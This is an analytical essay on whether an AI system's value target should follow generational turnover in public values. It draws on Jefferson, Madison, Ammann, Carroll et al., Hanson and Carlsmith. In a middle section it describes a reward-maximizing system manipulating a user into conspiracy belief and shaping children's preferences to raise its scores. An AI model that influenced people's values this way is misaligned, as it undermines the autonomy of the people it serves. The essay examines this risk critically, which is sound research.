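The argument for following value change caused by cohort replacement is that an AI system should answer to the people who are alive and affected by what it does. Cohort replacement changes who those people are, so the values the system follows should change too.

Thomas Jefferson made a similar argument about debts and laws in a September 1789 letter, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*. He asked whether one generation has a right to bind another and answered that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living" (usufruct is the right to use something and enjoy what it yields). He wrote that the dead have no rights over the earth, and that generations relate to each other as independent nations do.

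Jefferson calculated when a law should expire. He used a mortality table by the French naturalist Buffon to work out that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. He called enforcing a law for longer than that "an act of force, and not of right". If deaths and arrivals replace one adult in sixty each year, and most people die at about the same age, the same calculation gives about 30 years.

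Jefferson thought a new generation's power to repeal laws it dislikes was much weaker than it looks, because factions, bribery and unequal representation get in the way. Similarly, an AI system trained on old values may do harm even though it can be retrained, because retraining costs money and the people who benefit from the current settings may resist it. By Jefferson's reasoning, an estimate of public values should lapse after a fixed term unless a new survey renews it.

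In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, written in February 1790, Madison replied that the living inherit improvements as well as land. "The improvements made by the dead form a charge against the living", he wrote, and some debts, such as those taken on to repel an invasion, benefit people not yet born. He also feared that a constitution that kept expiring would lose the respect that comes with age, and that letting property laws lapse would set off violent struggles.

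Madison's point about debts is a good reason for an AI system to honor particular commitments. If it manages a scholarship fund, it should keep to the donor's terms after she dies, within limits. But A's disapproval isn't such a commitment. D's members don't owe it to A to keep disapproving, because they received no benefit in exchange for doing so. Madison's worry about instability is a reason to update a system gradually and predictably, but not a reason to avoid updating it.

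Madison also held that newcomers tacitly assent to existing laws, and that others may infer this assent "where no positive dissent appears". A developer could likewise infer that young users accept a system's settings if they never complain about them. But this inference is weak when users have little opportunity to dissent, and someone who has grown up with one assistant may not know that it could behave differently.

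Jefferson and Madison disagreed about who is entitled to a say, and neither claimed that later generations are wiser. Jefferson's basic point holds despite Madison's objections. People who have to live with a system's decisions have a claim to influence them, and those decisions no longer affect the dead.

If a system should answer to the living, that includes children, whom surveys of adults leave out even though the system may affect them for longer than anyone. Answering to people also doesn't require doing whatever most of them want. *Position* (2026), a workshop paper, rejects aggregated preferences as a target on the grounds that even coherent preferences often drive societies toward collapse. It proposes a fixed minimum of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, with adaptation to local values only above that minimum. This would limit the effect of cohort replacement,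 but what counts as lawful could still shift, because legislators change laws as the voters change.

### The case against following turnover

Value change through persuasion deserves respect because people who held the old view weighed the reasons and gave it up. In pure replacement nobody does this, because A's members died without being persuaded and D's members never held the old view as adults. According to this argument, replacement does not justify changing a system's target, however large the shift in the average.

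But the same standard counts against the old values. A's members presumably absorbed much of their disapproval in childhood, as Mannheim thought people absorb most of a culture. If D's approval doesn't count because nobody weighed any reasons for it, A's disapproval doesn't count either. The system would then have no more reason to stay at 30% than to move to 45%.

The claim that nobody weighed reasons may also be false, since some of D's members may have been persuaded before they were old enough to be surveyed. Individuals weigh reasons, so applying a standard that requires it means examining how each newcomer formed her values, which we can't learn from the deaths of A's members.

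The standard could also rule out most change within cohorts. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* paraphrases several recorded conversations. In it, the economist Robin Hanson says that argument is a relatively weak source of value change, because people mostly go along with the world as it changes around them. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz answers that this isn't true of him. If Hanson is right about most people, much of the 5-point rise in B and C would also fail the standard, leaving a value-tracking system with very little change it could follow.

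The argument still supports a narrower claim about evidence, which is that one group dying and another growing up is not, on its own, a reason to think the second group's values are better. It can become a reason when combined with other facts. D's members may know things that A's members didn't, for example because they grew up with openly gay classmates. The case for D's values is stronger if older people who learned the same things moved in the same direction. The rise in B and C gives some support to D's view, though aging or conformity could have produced it instead.

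Wide agreement within a cohort is weaker evidence for a view when people got it from the same source. If a million young people took a view from the same school textbook, their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than to a million. New generations can also lack knowledge that their elders had. A cohort that has never seen a polio ward may care less about vaccination, but that would be a poor reason to think vaccination matters less.

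Keswani and colleagues suggest that a system should give more weight to a person's recent choices when the change is legitimate, and treat random instability as noise. This works when the same person made both the earlier and the recent choices. In cohort replacement, the newer answers come from different people, who have no earlier answers to replace, so the task is to compare how different people came by their views.

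### Self-determination and upbringing

Nora Ammann, who works on the philosophy of AI alignment, has proposed a standard for making that comparison. She calls a value change legitimate or illegitimate according to how it came about, whatever the resulting value is. In each of her examples, someone comes to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, so he listens for weeks and goes to concerts until he appreciates the music. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it.

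Unlike Elsa, Daniel directs the process himself and can slow it, stop it or change its course at any time. Ammann thinks legitimacy depends largely on this kind of self-determination. A third person, Finley, comes to love jazz after a recommendation algorithm keeps showing Finley videos about it. Ammann considers this case mixed, because Finley could have stopped watching but never set out to change, and the company designed the algorithm mainly to make money.

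Ammann presents this as a starting point that needs testing on parenting and education. Those are the hard cases for cohort replacement. A five-year-old doesn't choose her upbringing and can't stop it, so a strict reading would make everyone's first values illegitimate.

A more workable reading is about what an upbringing leaves a person able to do later. If an eighteen-year-old can find out what other people believe, say that she disagrees with her parents, and leave their community without losing everything, she can correct her own values from then on. So if the members of D have had years of real opportunity to reconsider, their approval has a reasonable claim to legitimacy even though they first inherited it.

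Ammann also argues that blocking legitimate change is a harm in itself, because a society that stopped people from pursuing new interests and ideals would be exercising arbitrary power over them. Drawing on John Stuart Mill, she adds that people have often been wrong about what is right or valuable, so they should protect their ability to change their minds. An AI system that held everyone to the values of 2026 could do this kind of harm without deceiving anybody.

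It could also do so by accident. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who argues that people who adopt an explicit measure of something they value tend to stop noticing whatever the measure leaves out. Students who aim for high grades may neglect curiosity. A company that screens job applicants with AI may never discover that it should have been looking for a different quality. A value-tracking system that asks the same fifty questions for decades has a similar weakness. The questions must stay fixed to measure change, but a new generation may care most about something none of them covers.

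One objection is that people's deepest values are the ones they don't want to change, and that only their views about how to achieve those values should change. This may give each generation a reason to keep its deepest values, but it doesn't give the next generation a reason to accept them.

### When the system can change the values it follows

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which an AI system's actions can alter a person's preferences. A standard model scores everything the system does with a single reward function. In this model, the person's state of mind θ can change, and each θ has its own reward function. The same action can therefore score high under the person's later reward function and low under her earlier one.

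In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially scores this at −100, but seeing them turns him into a believer, who scores each later showing at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at each moment will convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead. Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences prevents this. But if Bob starts out as a believer, the same rule leads the system to keep him one, and to restore his interest if chance events make him lose it.

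Carroll and colleagues suggest that the model could also describe a group's combined preferences. The table shows five of their eight objectives applied to the invented population.

| Objective | Whose values score the system | Result in the invented population |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | People as they were at the start | 30% permanently, even after A has died |
| Real-time reward | People as they are at each moment | 30%, then 45% |
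| Final reward | People as they are at the end | 45% from the beginning |
| Natural shifts | People as they would have been without the system | 45%, unless the system influenced someone |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every set of values that people could come to hold | Only actions that none of these values ranks below having no system |

One of the remaining objectives forbids the system to alter how preferences develop, another makes it look only one step ahead, and a third scores everything by the values the designer considers correct. None of the eight is satisfactory, because each either can allow undesirable influence or is so restrictive that doing nothing may be the only permitted action. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers can't avoid judging which kinds of influence are acceptable.

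Turnover makes locking in initial preferences harder to defend for a population than for one person. A man who asks his assistant to refuse him fast food has some authority over his later self, because both are the same person and he made the request for his own sake. A's members have no such authority over D's members.

Cohort replacement also lets the system influence values with less loss of satisfaction. To convert Bob, the system has to take one action that he scores at −100. If it waits for Bob's generation to die and shows conspiracy theories to children, it may avoid that penalty, because the children have no earlier preference against the theories. A system that maximizes satisfaction at each moment would then have even more reason to shape the young than to persuade adults.

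The natural-shifts objective, which is based on what people would have valued if the system had never existed, seems like a good safeguard but is hard to apply to people who grew up using the system. Researchers can estimate those values for adults from what the adults said before they used it, but they have no such record for someone who has used an assistant since the age of six. Once a whole generation has grown up this way, researchers will have nobody of the same age to compare them with, unless a comparison group was arranged in advance.

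### Drift between generations and drift toward AI

Some writers on AI use "value drift" to mean the tendency of each generation's values to move away from those of the one before. Hanson uses this tendency to challenge fears about AI in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*. He argues that cultures have always changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. On his account, our descendants would soon have values very different from ours even without AI. In a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, he had warned that faster change and longer lives would bring more conflict between generations alive at the same time.

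Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody can predict from an AI's training what it will want once it is powerful, and that it will therefore probably kill us. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, replies that the same reasoning would apply equally to any descendants who changed through training or selection. Some people objected that AI differs because it changes faster, or because human desires are less pliable. He answers that culture makes humans quite pliable too, and that he doesn't see why it should matter how many years the change takes.

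In his Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), Hanson argues for welcoming descendants with different values because natural selection favors instincts to support one's descendants, even those who differ greatly. This is a weak reason, since natural selection also favored instincts for tribal violence in some circumstances, and few people think they ought to act on those. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson gives a better reason when he asks why our descendants shouldn't choose what they become, as we did.

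In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts for the sake of argument that future humans' values will drift until their world looks worthless to us. He points out that this is a reason for us to want more control over the future. In Carlsmith's account, Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks didn't try to make us more Greek. Carlsmith replies that almost anyone is glad to have the values they have. If we created beings who wanted to maximize suffering, they too would be glad we hadn't interfered.

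Carlsmith prefers to ask whether the Greeks would be glad, after full reflection, that they didn't control our values. Perhaps Aristotle would come to agree that slavery is wrong. If so, blocking abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson denies that reasoning had much to do with the change in values, and expects many ancients would object to how we treat gods, elders and family duty. Mowshowitz thinks an average Greek would approve of most of the change once the shock wore off.

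Researchers can't run this test on Aristotle, but they could run a version of it on living people. Members of B could spend time with members of D, hear their reasons and see how they live, and then say whether an AI system should have kept D's values closer to B's. If most said no, that would be evidence for the change from people with no stake in approving of it. If most said yes, the values of the young would still count, but the claim that they are an improvement would be weaker.

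Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, points out that if we want to preserve today's values from generational drift, an obvious but odd remedy is to keep the present generation alive and limit changes to the world. He notes that a permanent global regime to prevent such change might be worse than the drift. Someone who only wants her own values to survive could argue for them instead, which would be much easier.

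A commenter in *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, a collection of online discussions, argues that adding powerful beings with different values to the world is not always bad for us. If it were, population growth would be bad too, yet most people benefit from living among billions of others who trade and invent things. Another commenter replies that most humans care about one another to some degree, and that growth would be terrible if the newcomers were all sociopaths.

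Hanson is right that someone who accepts value drift between human generations can't argue that AI successors would be bad simply because their values would differ from ours. But that person can still reject value drift from AI, because the reasons for accepting it between human generations don't automatically apply to AI.

D's members count because they are people and decisions affect them. Whether future AI systems would count depends on whether they have interests of their own, and having similar values doesn't settle that. Human newcomers also arrive a few at a time, grow up among their elders and argue with them for decades. Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to assume that AIs trained to fit into our economy would share our values, or that laws would still protect humans once AIs held most of the power.

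In a separate case, AI systems have no claims of their own but shift what humans value. Hanson's comparison offers little help here, because someone can accept that each generation will form its own values and still object when a company decides what those values are. Hanson doesn't welcome all drift either, and warned in October 2026 that civilizations may keep rising and falling unless they find ways to adapt other than mass death and fragmentation.

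### Hard cases

Suppose a town has 100 adults, half of whom approve of some practice. An epidemic kills ten opponents and one supporter, so approval rises from 50% to 55%. The deaths had nothing to do with the merits of the practice, so the rise is no evidence that the practice is good. An AI system should still use the new figure, because the 89 survivors are the people who now have to live together, and holding the figure at 50% would give the remaining opponents extra weight on behalf of those who died.

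That answer is harder to accept if the supporters ran the hospital and turned opponents away. The survivors still have standing, but treating the new majority as a mandate would reward those who created it. A decision that would be hard to undo should wait until someone has investigated. Standing and evidence don't fully cover this case, because it also matters who caused the change and whether they gain from it.

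Emigration raises the question of who counts as affected. If twenty opponents move away instead of dying, approval among the remaining 80 people is 62.5%. A system that runs the town's buses should use that figure, but one that advises people all over the country should still count the twenty, who remain among its users. If their neighbors drove them out, the twenty should keep a say in the town's affairs, at least in whether they can return.

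Value change caused by differences in family size seems easier to judge. Vogl and Freese gave every family equal weight to measure how such differences affect opinion. If an AI system weighted people this way, each of five siblings would count a fifth as much as an only child. Nobody should lose influence because her parents had many children. A view's popularity among people from large families is also no evidence for or against it.

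Suppose a government takes over every school in the invented population and removes one side's arguments from the lessons. D's approval is then 90% instead of 55%, and the population's average is 57% instead of 45%, so schooling alone has turned a minority view into the majority view.

Schools always shape values, so we shouldn't discount D's members just because someone shaped theirs. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) notes that modern societies treat teaching fairness, tolerance and civic participation as a core task of institutions. The important difference is whether students can hear the other side and reject what they learned without punishment. D's members need a system that serves them as they are, but their agreement is weak evidence. The system should make the missing arguments easy to find, and nobody should use the 57% to make a permanent decision before D's members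 have had a chance to consider them.

AI assistants that shape a whole generation also create a conflict of interest. If a system's influence raises D's approval and the system then adopts the new average as its target, it is partly following its own influence. In a later version of their paper, *Constructive Alignment* (2026), Kanwal and Tran point out that a standard of satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish respecting people's agency from shaping what they want. They therefore want designers to regulate a system's influence on preferences as well as its success in meeting them. In their view, acceptable changes are those that people endorse on reflection, with good information and without manipulation.

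An assistant that patiently answers a teenager's questions about ethics will influence her, and may do so better than her school does. A rule against all influence would forbid such answers. The objection to AI influence is strongest when the influence is hidden, when it pushes millions of people the same way, or when nobody outside the AI company can check it.

Life extension creates the opposite problem. If longer lives cut yearly turnover from one adult in sixty to one in six hundred, replacing a third of the population would take 200 years instead of 20. Jefferson's term for a law would grow from about 30 years to about 300. His principle that the earth belongs to the living would do little to protect the young from older generations, because those generations would still make up most of the living.

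In that world, almost all change would have to come from adults changing their minds, which might please someone who thinks that only persuasion makes change legitimate. However, panel surveys suggest that adults rarely revise most of their views, so mistakes could last for centuries. There would also be fewer new people to see an old practice for the first time, which is useful even though turnover never proved that the newcomers were right. A system serving such a society should follow the majority on shared matters but leave the young plenty of room to live differently.

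### Three rules for the invented population

The simplest rule is to follow everyone alive. It sets the target at 45% after twenty years and treats B, C and D equally.

A second rule counts only within-cohort change. B and C each rose by 5 points, so the rule raises the original 30% to 35%. This assumes that A's members would also have risen by 5 points if they had lived. If the system instead keeps them at their last known 20%, the target is 33%. Either way, a third of the people counted are dead, and D's members are left out. Leaving out the dead as well would give 40%, the average of B and C.

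The gap between the two rules widens if the trends continue.

| | Start | 20 years | 40 years | 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow everyone alive | 30% | 45% | 60% | 75% |
| Count only within-cohort change | 30% | 35% | 40% | 45% |
| Share of the second rule's population still alive | all | two-thirds | one-third | none |

Under the second rule, after sixty years the system would be serving the imagined opinions of people who have all died. A developer could periodically restart the calculation with the people then alive, but each restart would add all the newcomers at once, and the target would change abruptly. The rule also doesn't do what its supporters want, because persuasion is only one source of change within cohorts.

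Following the values of everyone alive has different problems. The system would treat a generation that thought its values through the same as one that a government or a company trained to agree. Anyone who controls schools or AI assistants would also have a reason to influence children's values, since the system will adopt whatever those children come to value. A company, for example, might try to produce a generation that is easy to satisfy with its products.

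A third rule also sets the target at 45%, but it requires the developer to record where the change came from. The record would show that 3.3 of the 15 points came from change within cohorts and 11.7 from replacement. It would also include what D's members say about how they formed their views, and how much contact they had with the system while growing up. Good evidence that the system shaped their values would trigger an outside review.

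For example, researchers could randomly give some children an ordinary assistant and others a version that avoids moral topics. Suppose approval at 18 is 55% in the first group and 45% in the second. With 500 people in each group, chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. If nearly everyone in D used the ordinary assistant, its influence added 10 points to D's approval and 3.3 points to the population average, which would otherwise have been about 42%.

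The reviewers should not set the target at 42%, because that would repeat the second rule's mistake on a smaller scale by assigning D's members opinions they don't hold. They could instead require changes to the assistant before the next cohort grows up with it, and delay decisions that would be hard to reverse. They could also tell D's members how the assistant influenced them, present the arguments it left out, and ask them again some months later. If approval stays near 55%, D's members have done what critics of turnover asked for, and the change deserves as much respect as one that adults went through.

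This rule is the best of the three, but it is expensive and easy to get wrong. It requires birth years, repeated interviews and information about children's use of AI, all of which raise privacy concerns. The experiment has to start years before anyone knows whether it will be needed. It will probably understate the assistant's influence, since children in the second group will have friends in the first. A review will miss influence from other companies' systems unless those companies share their data.

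Reviewers could also abuse their power. Older people who dislike what the young believe will be tempted to blame AI for it, and a company that likes the result will deny having had any influence, so neither should run the review. Jefferson preferred laws that expire, and any delay should likewise end on a fixed date unless new evidence justifies another. Otherwise the reviewers could make D's members wait until old age.
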